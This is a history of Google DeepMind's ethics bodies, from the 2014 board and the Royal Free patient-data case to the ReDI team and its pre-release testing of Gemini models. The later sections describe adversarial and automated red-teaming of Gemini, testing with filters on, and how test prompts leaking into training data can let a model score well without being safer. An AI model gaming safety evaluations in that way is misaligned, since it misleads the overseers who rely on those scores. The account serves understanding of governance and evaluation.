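# Origins and history of Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI) team

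## What is ReDI, and what ethics bodies did DeepMind have by 2017?

Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI) is a team at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's most advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff tested new AI models before release, wrote ethics and safety policies for new capabilities, and supported the internal councils that review the company's work. Google DeepMind's job advertisements describe these duties. The *Data Scientist, Responsible Development and Innovation* would gather data for safety evaluations, while the *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher* would write policies on risks such as persuasion and robotics. The *AGI Safety Manager* would run the AGI Safety Council, an internal group concerned with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. ReDI's work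 differed from technical safety research, which develops methods for making AI systems reliable, such as ways of training a model to do what its designers intended. ReDI's staff checked how a given model behaved and worked out what the company should accept from it.

In 2025, the team advertised for a *Senior Psychologist*, and the job notice gives an idea of how such a policy is developed. The psychologist would review research on child development and on how people relate to computers, consult experts, and draft guidelines for how models should treat children and other users. The psychologist would then turn the guidelines into training datasets and test protocols, and advise the teams building the models. ReDI did original research only "when necessary", to inform the guidelines.

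The name ReDI was in use by spring 2024. By then, DeepMind had been setting up ethics bodies for ten years. At the end of 2017 it had a secret board for AGI, a public panel for its health projects and a new research unit on AI's effects on society. No known document shows a continuous succession from any of them to ReDI.

### The ethics board of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought the London company in 2014. Shead (2016) reported in Business Insider that the founders would sell only if Google promised to look into the ethics of the technology it was buying, and that Google set up an ethics board at their request. Hassabis wanted the board to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. In remarks that 9to5Google reproduced, he conceded that DeepMind's systems were still playing Atari games, but said "we are on the first rungs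 of the ladder".

The board's intended powers became public only years later. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary of the profile, the deal kept Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. This account rests on one unnamed person familiar with the transaction. If it is right, the board had a very large power on paper, but there was no AGI for it to control. That power also gave it no obvious say over a hospital app, which is where DeepMind's trouble started.

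Almost nothing else about the board became public. Shead found in March 2016 that both companies refused to say who sat on it. Suleyman had said in 2015 that he wanted to publish the names, but Nature World News (2016) reported that December that they were still secret. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) cited Guardian reports that DeepMind would not confirm that the board had officially met.

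Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes a gathering at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong identifies as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. According to Mallaby, they then used what they had heard to double-cross Hassabis, who was angry at the founding of the rival laboratory OpenAI. The "safety board" was probably the 2014 ethics board, though the review does not confirm this. Hassabis lost faith in governance boards. In a passage of the book that williamkiely quotes on LessWrong, he says that even with such a board, "it probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

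### The Royal Free case and the health review panel

DeepMind's first serious ethical trouble came from a health project that had little to do with AI and nothing to do with AGI. In July 2015 clinicians from the Royal Free London, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), approached the company, and they began a project on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The condition affects 13 to 18 per cent of people admitted to hospital and has no symptoms at first (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). DeepMind built Streams, a phone app that used no machine learning. It sent alerts from the NHS's standard formula for interpreting a blood test directly to a doctor or nurse.

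To test it, DeepMind received real patient records. Inside Privacy reported that the Royal Free signed an agreement with Google UK on 30 September 2015 covering partial, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The hospital transferred the data, which went back five years, in October and November. New Scientist ran a critical feature in April 2016, and the campaign group medConfidential complained to the authorities in June. According to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), the National Data Guardian, an official who watches over the confidentiality of health records, said in February 2017 that the copying had an "inappropriate legal basis".

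On 3 July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the hospital trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explained that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records and that the trust had told them too little about it. A companion post, the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, added that the trust had assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind had the data, and had not shown that testing an app required 1.6 million records. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit, among other things, but the ICO did not fine it. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), thought a fine would have been hard to justify,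 since the law allowed one only for a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

The hospital was legally responsible for all of this. Data protection law distinguishes the controller, who decides what happens to personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. The ICO accepted that DeepMind had been a processor, so it did not find that DeepMind had broken the law. Suleyman and King (2017) made that point for the company in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, but they also conceded that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. They wrote that the company had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, when it should have been accountable to patients and the public as well, and admitted, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

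DeepMind Health, the division responsible for Streams, also had outside reviewers. Its Independent Review Panel was very different from the 2014 board. Suleyman picked the panel's nine unpaid members, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it. Members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak freely to the press. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts (it spent £59,315 in the first year) and asked only for a public annual report in return.

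The panel spent the money on legal and security reviews. A lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts with the hospital or breached confidence. Security analysts examined the app and the data centre and found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel wrote its first report before the ICO had finished investigating, and left the regulator to decide whether the transfer was legal. By the time the report was published, the panel agreed that the original deal had been illegal, according to the BBC's *Google NHS deal rebuked again by DeepMind panel*.

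Despite its access, the panel did not always ask the obvious questions. When a journalist asked how DeepMind's plans for the Royal Free had changed over time, panel member Eileen Burbidge told Quartz that the reviewers had not discussed this with the company. That is a serious omission, because how much data a project needs depends on its purpose. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also examined DeepMind Health's business model and its ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company. BloombergQuint reported the result under the headline *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). The panel also drew up twelve principles, covering matters from privacy to reasonable profit, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by them each year.

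It is unclear whether DeepMind set up the panel before it faced criticism. Suleyman and King wrote that the company had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", and the panel says it was announced when DeepMind Health was founded in February 2016, two months before the New Scientist feature. But according to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, DeepMind invited the reviewers in June 2016, in response to criticism. DeepMind may have announced the idea in February and recruited the members in June, which would make each account partly right.

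In 2018, Royal Free London announced that the audit the ICO had demanded found the hospital's use of Streams lawful. That November, news came that the app and its team would move to Google Health UK. In July 2019, the ICO said it had no outstanding concerns.

### DeepMind Ethics & Society

Three months after the ruling, on 3 October 2017, DeepMind launched a research unit on the social effects of AI. The unit had been in development for 18 months, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017), so work began around April 2016, the month of the New Scientist feature and well over a year before the ICO ruled. Some reporters connected the launch to the ruling, as in SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). The ruling did not start the work, but it may have affected how DeepMind presented it.

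Legassick and Harding (2017), who led the unit, set out its two aims in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. It would "help technologists put ethics into practice" and help the wider public foresee and steer AI's effects so that everyone benefits. Their premise was that AI applications should remain under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes, and they said that working out what this means in practice would take research. Both leaders came from outside DeepMind's research side. Verity Harding had advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister and had run public policy for Google in Europe. Sean Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy.

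The unit began with eight full-time staff and planned to have about 25 within a year. Six outside fellows were to advise it: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute. Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* (2017) reported that the fellows had not signed non-disclosure agreements, an arrangement that followed the model of the health panel. DeepMind seems to have given them some part in oversight as well as advice, judging by the launch material that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics quoted in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* within days of the announcement.

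Five principles were to guide the research. It should benefit society, rest on evidence, be open (including about funding), draw on many disciplines, and include the public. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists most of them. The principles cover how to do research well, but not which systems DeepMind should decline to build or who would decide. The research themes came closer to the company's business: privacy and fairness, economic effects, governance and accountability, managing AI risk, and whose morality an AI system should follow.

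SiliconANGLE reported that the unit would write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work, a task that ReDI would also have. DeepMind's undated page *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* describes ethicists and policy researchers who worked closely with the AI researchers to understand how technical advances would affect society and to find ways of reducing risk. It lists technical safety separately, as research into making systems provably safe. But in the launch statement, Legassick and Harding did not say that the unit could approve, delay or stop a project, and Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* found no indication that it would examine DeepMind's own work. Another internal group, the Institutional Review Committee, reviewed individual projects.

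DeepMind's openness about the new unit drew attention to its secrecy about the old board. Gizmodo Australia asked what the board had done in the three and a half years since the acquisition. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* reported that Natasha Lomas had called on DeepMind in TechCrunch to release the members' names. Suleyman's answer to Wired UK, which Quartz repeated, was that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, a problem with an outlook of 10 to 30 years. This explains why the board had played no visible part in the Royal Free affair, but not why its members had to be anonymous. If anything, working on a distant problem should have made disclosure easier, since the board had no current products or trade secrets to discuss.

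DeepMind had promised to publish all of the unit's research, and IBTimes UK reported that publication would start in 2018. It is hard to establish what the unit published in 2018 and 2019, but its events and funding are a little better documented. In late 2017 it helped put on a public session about algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the British armed forces, according to *2017* (2017), DeepMind's review of its year. On its undated page, DeepMind also says that it supported the Royal Society and the RSA, two British learned bodies, in running public discussions and citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence on a question and deliberate. It also made unrestricted grants to several universities. The lack of restrictions partly addresses the worry that a company paying for ethics research will get the conclusions it likes, although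 the company still chose whom to pay. DeepMind gives no amounts or dates for the grants, does not name the universities, and mentions no paper by the unit.

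## What replaced the ethics unit between 2018 and 2023?

DeepMind is not known to have announced that it closed, merged or renamed DeepMind Ethics & Society. Sometime between 2018 and 2022, the company stopped using the name in public accounts of its ethics work, but the work continued. An internal committee reviewed DeepMind's projects, researchers kept publishing on ethics, and one of the unit's two leaders ran a team for policy and outside partnerships.

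### The fate of the unit

The dates are approximate because the best evidence for the unit's later years is the undated page on which DeepMind also listed its university grants. The page describes DeepMind Ethics & Society as a working team, though elsewhere on it the company writes "our ethics team". It also mentions public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed the best known of these in July 2018, so the unit probably still had its name then. At the end of 2019, *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019) listed ethics and safety research among the backgrounds that DeepMind recruited from but did not mention the unit. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, did not mention it either when she explained the company's approach to ethics in May 2022.

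None of this proves that the unit had closed. An executive's blog post might not list every team, and DeepMind could have renamed the unit without announcing it.

Verity Harding's later job is a better clue. According to *Verity Harding*, a Jesus College, Cambridge profile from her secondment, she had been DeepMind's global head of Policy and Partnerships, "a research and engagement unit she founded" to explore AI's effects on the real world. That description closely resembles the 2017 unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. DeepMind may have renamed it, or Harding may have built a new team that took over some of its work. The later career of Sean Legassick, who led Ethics & Society with her, is harder to trace.

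### Suleyman's departure

Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who had led DeepMind's ethics work, left in the same period. He had already lost day-to-day control of a health unit he had built up to 100 people when Google announced in late 2018 that the Streams team would join Google Health. In August 2019, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that he was on leave after controversy over some of his projects. A DeepMind spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years" and gave no other reason. He had also sat on Google's panel of outside experts on AI ethics and, according to Bloomberg, on a smaller internal group that vetted particular projects after an uproar over a Pentagon contract.

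Suleyman never returned to DeepMind, and in December he announced that he would join Google to work on the "opportunities & impacts" of applied AI. *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (Shead, 2019) describes the true reason for his departure as unclear. Some people attributed it to tension between DeepMind and Google. He also had less financial reason to stay, since the period in which DeepMind's founders could earn further payments from the 2014 sale had ended that March. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*, written when he later left Google for the venture capital firm Greylock, mentions staff complaints that his management style was aggressive.

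Ibrahim joined DeepMind in April 2018, sixteen months before Suleyman's leave, and began to reorganise its ethics governance soon after joining. These dates do not strongly support the explanation that the ethics unit ended because Suleyman, its patron, left. By the time he left, Hassabis had written a post crediting Ibrahim and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the vice-president of research, with much of the work of building an organisation that did its research "thoughtfully and responsibly". In the same post, Hassabis thanked Suleyman for projects on energy, phone batteries and health, and did not mention ethics.

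### From an unnamed group to a review committee

Ibrahim had come from the online education company Coursera, where she was also chief operating officer. Ibrahim (2022) writes in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* that one of her first initiatives at DeepMind was to formalise a multidisciplinary leadership group that advised on the risks and social impact of the company's research. "Formalise" suggests that some version of the group already existed. She did not give it a name or specific objective until it had met several times, because she wanted its members to speak candidly about what responsibility meant to them before they settled on a task.

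She did not name the group in 2022 either, so its relation to DeepMind's other review bodies is uncertain. A Fast Company profile of Helen King, an executive in charge of responsibility at Google DeepMind, dates the company's review council to 2018. But McKee, a Google DeepMind researcher, writes in *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023) that the Institutional Review Committee (IRC) was established in 2019. Griffin, Howard and colleagues write in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that the Responsibility and Safety Council, the later review body, had worked with DeepMind's researchers since before the first AlphaFold release in 2021, but the reviewing body at that time was the IRC.

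The simplest explanation is that all of these were one body, which began meeting without a name in 2018, became the IRC in 2019 and later took the council's name. Ibrahim's slow start would explain the one-year gap between the two founding dates. But no known source confirms this, and the leadership group could have been a separate body of senior managers above the committee.

Much more is known about how the IRC worked. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), it met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, policy staff, and safety and security experts. They could propose ways to spread a technology's benefits, suggest changing or slowing down particular research or applications, and identify projects that needed advice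 from outside the company.

The company also had a set of Operating Principles, which included a list of things DeepMind would not pursue, such as weapons, some kinds of surveillance, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. The IRC therefore had projects to review and written limits to judge them by, both of which DeepMind Ethics & Society lacked, going by its leaders' description at the launch.

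Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the committee suggested and endorsed things, but they do not say whether it could forbid a project or who decided when a research team rejected its advice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), which drew on workshops with 42 members of public and private research institutions and eight expert interviews, found that some corporate committees could halt a project while others only made recommendations.

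The same study helps to show how a committee like DeepMind's differed from a university research ethics committee. A university committee traditionally protects research participants, for instance by checking that they have given informed consent. It does not consider what the finished research might do to society, and it usually reviews a project only once, before the work starts. Much AI research involves no human participants, so it never reaches such a committee. Company committees tended to consider a wider range of issues and to have more staff, but none of those in the study had outside or lay members, and little about their procedures was public.

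DeepMind's executives mention no outside members of the IRC either. This is a weakness by McKee's own standard, since he recommends that reviewers include community representatives and have no conflicting interest in the results. Even employees who have no part in a project have a stake in the company's success. However, McKee also used a language model to go through papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, and found that only about 26 per cent of those that had collected new data from people reported any independent review.

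### The AlphaFold review

AlphaFold is the only project for which DeepMind has described the IRC's work in detail. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape helps determine what it does in the body. Finding the shape by experiment could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of amino acids.

In 2020, while preparing for CASP, a biennial contest in protein structure prediction, DeepMind realised that its system might be good enough to be widely useful. It had to work out what biologists would do with the predictions, what might go wrong, and how to share them. Many of these questions lay outside its expertise, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Griffin and colleagues recall that few people were discussing AI and biosecurity at the time.

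The most serious worry was that AlphaFold could help someone cause harm with proteins, by accident or on purpose. DeepMind began cautiously, but its advisers persuaded it that the system would not make this meaningfully easier, because so many practical barriers would remain. The 2022 account does not list the barriers. Many of the advisers argued strongly for free and wide access. Writing about the third version of AlphaFold, Griffin and colleagues argue more specifically that the risk is low because AlphaFold predicts the structures of molecules and cannot design new ones. They also compare it with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures that already included those of some viral proteins.

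This argument is reasonable for AlphaFold as a tool but less reassuring for AlphaFold as research. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that the breakthrough supported progress in protein design, and design models are the biological AI tools that worry biosecurity specialists most. Part of any risk from publishing AlphaFold's method would therefore come from what other people built with it. DeepMind accepted in 2022 that future advances would need careful evaluation, but it did not say how much its reviewers had considered this indirect effect.

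The outside advice had its clearest effect on AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. DeepMind had considered leaving them out. Experimental biologists explained that they needed to know how far to trust each part of a structure, and the experts advised DeepMind to keep the uncertain predictions and label them. This affected a lot of data, because only about 36 per cent of the predictions were high-confidence when DeepMind published structures for all human proteins in 2021, according to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. is rapidly transforming biological research*. Experiments had previously found structures for just 17 per cent of human proteins. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that a low score is also informative, because it is a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape to predict.

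Another concern was that a free tool might mostly help already well-funded scientists. The advisers encouraged DeepMind to give extra support to neglected fields, such as research on tropical diseases that mainly affect poor countries.

The IRC then endorsed a release plan with several parts:

- DeepMind would publish its methods in peer-reviewed papers, two of them in Nature, with open-source code.
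- The European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, would host a free database of predictions, with 3D images that clearly marked high and low confidence.
- DeepMind would form closer partnerships with underfunded research groups. One was the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which works on Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

By July 2022, the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known to science. In September 2022, DeepMind said it knew of no misuse.

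The detailed account of the review is DeepMind's own. Its authors include Kavukcuoglu, who ran research at the company, and Ibrahim, who ran its operations, so they were describing a success for which they were partly responsible. They do not name the experts, publish the experts' advice or mention any disagreement within the committee. TNW's similar account is based on an interview with Ibrahim. When Hassabis announced the larger database in July 2022, he mentioned the consultation but did not elaborate on the potential risks, as AI in Business' *DeepMind’s AlphaFold Release Launches Era of ‘Digital Biology’ Powered by AI* pointed out.

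Even if the account is accurate, AlphaFold was a fairly easy case. The benefits were large, the advisers thought the added danger was small, and publishing the structures brought DeepMind a great deal of credit. The review improved the release, and the decision on uncertain predictions is good evidence that DeepMind listened. A project that the company badly wanted to release and the committee wanted to stop would be a harder test. DeepMind has said that its reviewers suggested changing or slowing some work, but it has given no example.

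### Ethics research and "pioneering responsibly"

While the committee reviewed projects, other staff continued the kind of research that DeepMind Ethics & Society had promised. One was Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who had taught at Oxford and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan. He joined as a research scientist in August 2017, two months before the unit's launch, according to me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*. His subjects include distributive justice, human rights and value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values. Value alignment overlaps with one of the unit's original themes. Gabriel stayed after the unit's name disappeared. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* programme for 2026–27 lists him as head of Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team.

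Ibrahim's 2022 post mentions other research from the previous two years on decolonial approaches to AI, fairness to queer people, and the ethical and social risks of language models. The language model paper came out in 2021, before ChatGPT made such systems familiar to the public. Language models were also closer to DeepMind's later business than AlphaFold was. They carry broader risks because a chatbot can give millions of people bad advice on almost any subject, while AlphaFold only predicts protein structures for specialists.

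By then DeepMind called all of this "pioneering responsibly". Ibrahim introduced the phrase in May 2022 as a term that the company "now" championed. Four months later, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind had been built on pioneering responsibly "from the outset". The company's concern with ethics went back at least to the 2014 sale, but the slogan seems to have been newer. It covered the review committee, the research, the outside consultations and a series of internal Responsible AI Community sessions, for which several hundred people had signed up. After the merger, it also became the name of a team.

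DeepMind largely ran its own ethics reviews until it merged with Google Brain in 2023, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* noted when Google announced the new division. In June 2023, after the merger, Ibrahim told TNW that an internal committee of researchers, ethicists, engineers and policy staff still met regularly to discuss the laboratory's work.

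## How did ReDI take shape after the 2023 merger, and how did Gemini change its work?

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI group in its research division, to form Google DeepMind. The new unit had to supply models for Google's products as well as do research. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the first joint project would be a series of powerful multimodal models, which became Gemini. Multimodal models handle images, sound and video as well as text.

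In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis wrote that the unit needed to work faster and make decisions more simply. He announced a vice-president of product and a board to oversee research progress, but did not mention the people who reviewed DeepMind's projects for ethics and safety. Google's responsible AI researchers stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, who had been an outside fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society in 2017. So at first, many of Google's responsible AI specialists worked in a different division from the people building its most capable models.

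### From Pioneering Responsibly to ReDI

The earliest known use of ReDI's full name is in a statement from 27 October 2023, six months after the merger and about six months before the job advertisements of spring 2024. In it, Google DeepMind (2023) described "a dedicated Responsible Development and Innovation team". Google DeepMind was one of six companies that published their safety policies for Britain's AI Safety Summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The available copy of the statement dates from September 2024, but it still refers to the summit as upcoming, so the company had probably not revised it.

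Less than four weeks later, the company used a different name, Pioneering Responsibly. In the description of its recruitment video *Putting ethics into practice* (2023), Google DeepMind introduced "Dawn", the team's director, who gets colleagues to think about the unintended consequences of their work. She is almost certainly Dawn Bloxwich, who worked with Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) on *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, a paper about how the company tests its models. CNBC later listed Bloxwich under Responsible Development & Innovation in the description of an undated podcast.

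Most likely, the company renamed the team in autumn 2023 and the video, which would have taken time to film and edit, still used the old name. But Pioneering Responsibly might have been a larger group that included ReDI, or Bloxwich might have changed jobs.

According to Team4Tech's *Suzan (Sam) Miller*, Miller was ReDI's governance director and led its Emerging Impacts Team, which tried to anticipate what future models would be able to do. She had previously been general counsel of Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm.

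### The councils and the neighbouring teams

ReDI gathered evidence about models for two councils of senior staff. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page says that the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's 2018 commitments on what its AI should and should not do.

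Google DeepMind wrote in October 2023 that the RSC had met regularly for more than five years, so it began before October 2018. This makes it more likely that the RSC was the same body as the Institutional Review Committee, which had reviewed AlphaFold. Its membership seems to have changed, though. The committee had drawn on staff from many disciplines, whereas in 2023 the company described the RSC as a rotating group of senior leaders chosen to represent different teams.

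Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council. The council deals with extreme risks, which may come from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its designers did not intend), misuse, or structural causes, such as AI changing relations between institutions. Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI Safety Manager in ReDI, with a deadline of 6 May 2024, and described the post as the "first operational hire" supporting the council, so the council had started without dedicated operational staff. The manager would help decide how the council worked, which suggests that its procedures were still unsettled months after the first Gemini release.

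ReDI's testing overlapped with that of the technical safety teams. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a separate Frontier Safety team that anticipates and evaluates capabilities that could lead to extreme harm. ReDI's head of evaluations was supposed to combine results from across the organisation, including from the autonomy and cybersecurity teams, into one account of a model's safety, so ReDI depended partly on tests that other teams ran.

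ReDI is separate from Google's similarly named Responsible Innovation team, RESIN. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* says that Gennai founded RESIN in 2018 to put the AI Principles into practice across Google's products. RESIN belonged to Google's global affairs division, to which Google later moved a responsibility team from Google DeepMind in 2026. In January 2024 RESIN lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to a Wired report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* adds that 90 per cent of the staff moved to trust and safety, another team in global affairs. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

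Three months later, Google reorganised its other responsibility teams. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This reversed the arrangement of the previous April. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai presented the changes as a way to make accountability clearer, though most of his note was about making decisions faster.

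In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, published that January, Çakmakli (2024) described a Google Research team of designers and researchers who applied responsible AI practices to product design. Pichai did not say how many people were moving or whether any of them would join ReDI. Google DeepMind had several ethics and safety teams, so ReDI may not have absorbed them all.

### What ReDI hired people to do

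Job advertisements from 2024 and 2025 show how much of ReDI's work had come to depend on model releases. In summer 2024 Google DeepMind sought a head of evaluations for ReDI to manage a team of specialists and oversee testing before each launch. The job covered internal tests to inform release decisions, tests by outside organisations, and tests that let developers check a model against the company's policies. The head of evaluations would report findings to the leaders of both Google DeepMind and Google, and help ensure that the company kept its promises to outsiders. Candidates needed to know how to expand testing while spending less effort on established kinds of model and more on new ones.

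Google DeepMind wanted ReDI's data scientist to work with outside vendors on improving the collections of prompts for these tests, to look for gaps in their coverage of sensitive subjects such as child safety, and to check how accurately human raters had judged the models' answers. The data scientist would also gather data for training models. It makes sense for one team to do both, since the same expertise helps in writing good tests and good training examples. But if the same prompts end up in both the tests and the training data, a model can do well on the tests without being any safer in general.

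The policy researcher would deal with problems that older content rules did not cover well. A rule against hate speech, for example, does not settle how hard a chatbot may try to persuade someone, how much it should adapt to what it knows about a user, or what an AI agent or robot may do without asking. Google DeepMind expected the researcher to identify such risks, write policies describing ideal behaviour and, like ReDI's psychologist, turn those policies into datasets and tests. The researcher would also help each development team decide what counted as a significant result.

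### How a Gemini model reaches the public

Google has published a fairly detailed account of the checks on Gemini 1.0, the first generation. A revised version of the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), covers both Ultra, the largest model, and Gemini Advanced, the chatbot that gave people access to Ultra.

ReDI first prepared a written assessment of the model's likely benefits and harms, which the RSC reviewed. For Gemini, ReDI considered sexual, violent and hateful content, harm to children, the use of image and video understanding for surveillance, and wider economic and environmental effects. According to Google DeepMind's summit statement, ReDI prepared these assessments with the developers and updated them as a model changed. Policies on matters such as harassment and dangerous instructions then defined what the company would measure before launch.

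The developers ran their own tests during training to find and fix problems. Near the end of important stages, a group outside the development team ran assurance evaluations, whose results help decision-makers judge whether a model is safe and responsible to release. This group kept its prompts secret from the developers and gave them only general findings. Weidinger and colleagues explain that it did so because test questions can get into a model's training data, and because a score stops being a good measure once people start working to improve it.

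It is unclear whether ReDI ran the assurance evaluations from the beginning. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Research Engineer* to do this work, which had a January 2024 deadline, did not mention ReDI. By that summer, the job of ReDI's head of evaluations included these evaluations.

Google tested text answers in 12 languages with adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad answers. The models especially needed to improve on medical advice and harassment. For images, Google asked experienced content moderators to find pictures and write questions about them. Early models sometimes wrote captions that broke the rules, so the developers worked on safety measures for images, and later results improved. To test whether the models could help with weapons, experts judged their answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google also asked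 more than 360 closed questions about chemical hazards. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

Outside groups tested a December 2023 version of Ultra over several weeks. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but they could not examine the model's internal parameters, and Google wanted most of the testing done with safety filters on. Testing with the filters on gives a realistic picture of what an ordinary user would see, but less information about what the model could do if someone got around them.

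Google's AI Principles team, probably RESIN or its successor, then assessed the risks of the Gemini Advanced chatbot in a separate product review before launch. As part of the testing, 164 Google employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, and raters provided over 100,000 safety ratings.

The RSC considered both ReDI's assessment and the test results. According to the summit statement, the RSC could recommend whether to continue developing or releasing a model, and on what conditions. It could also ask for new work. Weidinger and colleagues write that reviews of early multimodal models showed a need for better ways to measure discrimination across combinations of text, images and video, and that staff then developed new tests.

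It is unclear who made the final decision after a recommendation. Google also had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives for novel and high-risk cases, so the decision probably lay with senior executives at Google DeepMind or Google. As with AlphaFold, Google has not described any disagreement over a release.

### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short public document about how a model works and how its developer tested it. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this seemed to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

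A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including assurance evaluations, and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". The spokesperson had first said this on 2 April, but a week later no card had appeared. The reply does not really answer the complaint. Google had promised to publish information as well as run tests, and without a report nobody outside the company could judge whether the tests were adequate.

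The longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed that summer. It confirms that people outside the development team ran the assurance evaluations and that the RSC received the results as part of its release review. It also gives many more figures than the Gemini 1.0 report. When Google used AI models to attack its own models automatically, the rate of dangerous content was 43.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3 per cent for 2.5 Pro. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often ordinary users would see such content. In another set of automated tests, 2.5 Pro broke the rules for English text 0.9 per cent less often than 1.5 Pro, and the rules for questions about images 1.8 per cent more often. Google found no egregious cases among the image failures.

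The assurance results on content and bias contain no such numbers, although they were meant to inform the release decision. Google says the models met its child safety thresholds, which it doesn't state, and that violation rates were lower than before for most kinds of input. It also found that the models were more likely to make unfounded guesses about people in photographs who had lighter skin. Google could have published the thresholds and scores without revealing the prompts, which there is good reason to keep secret.

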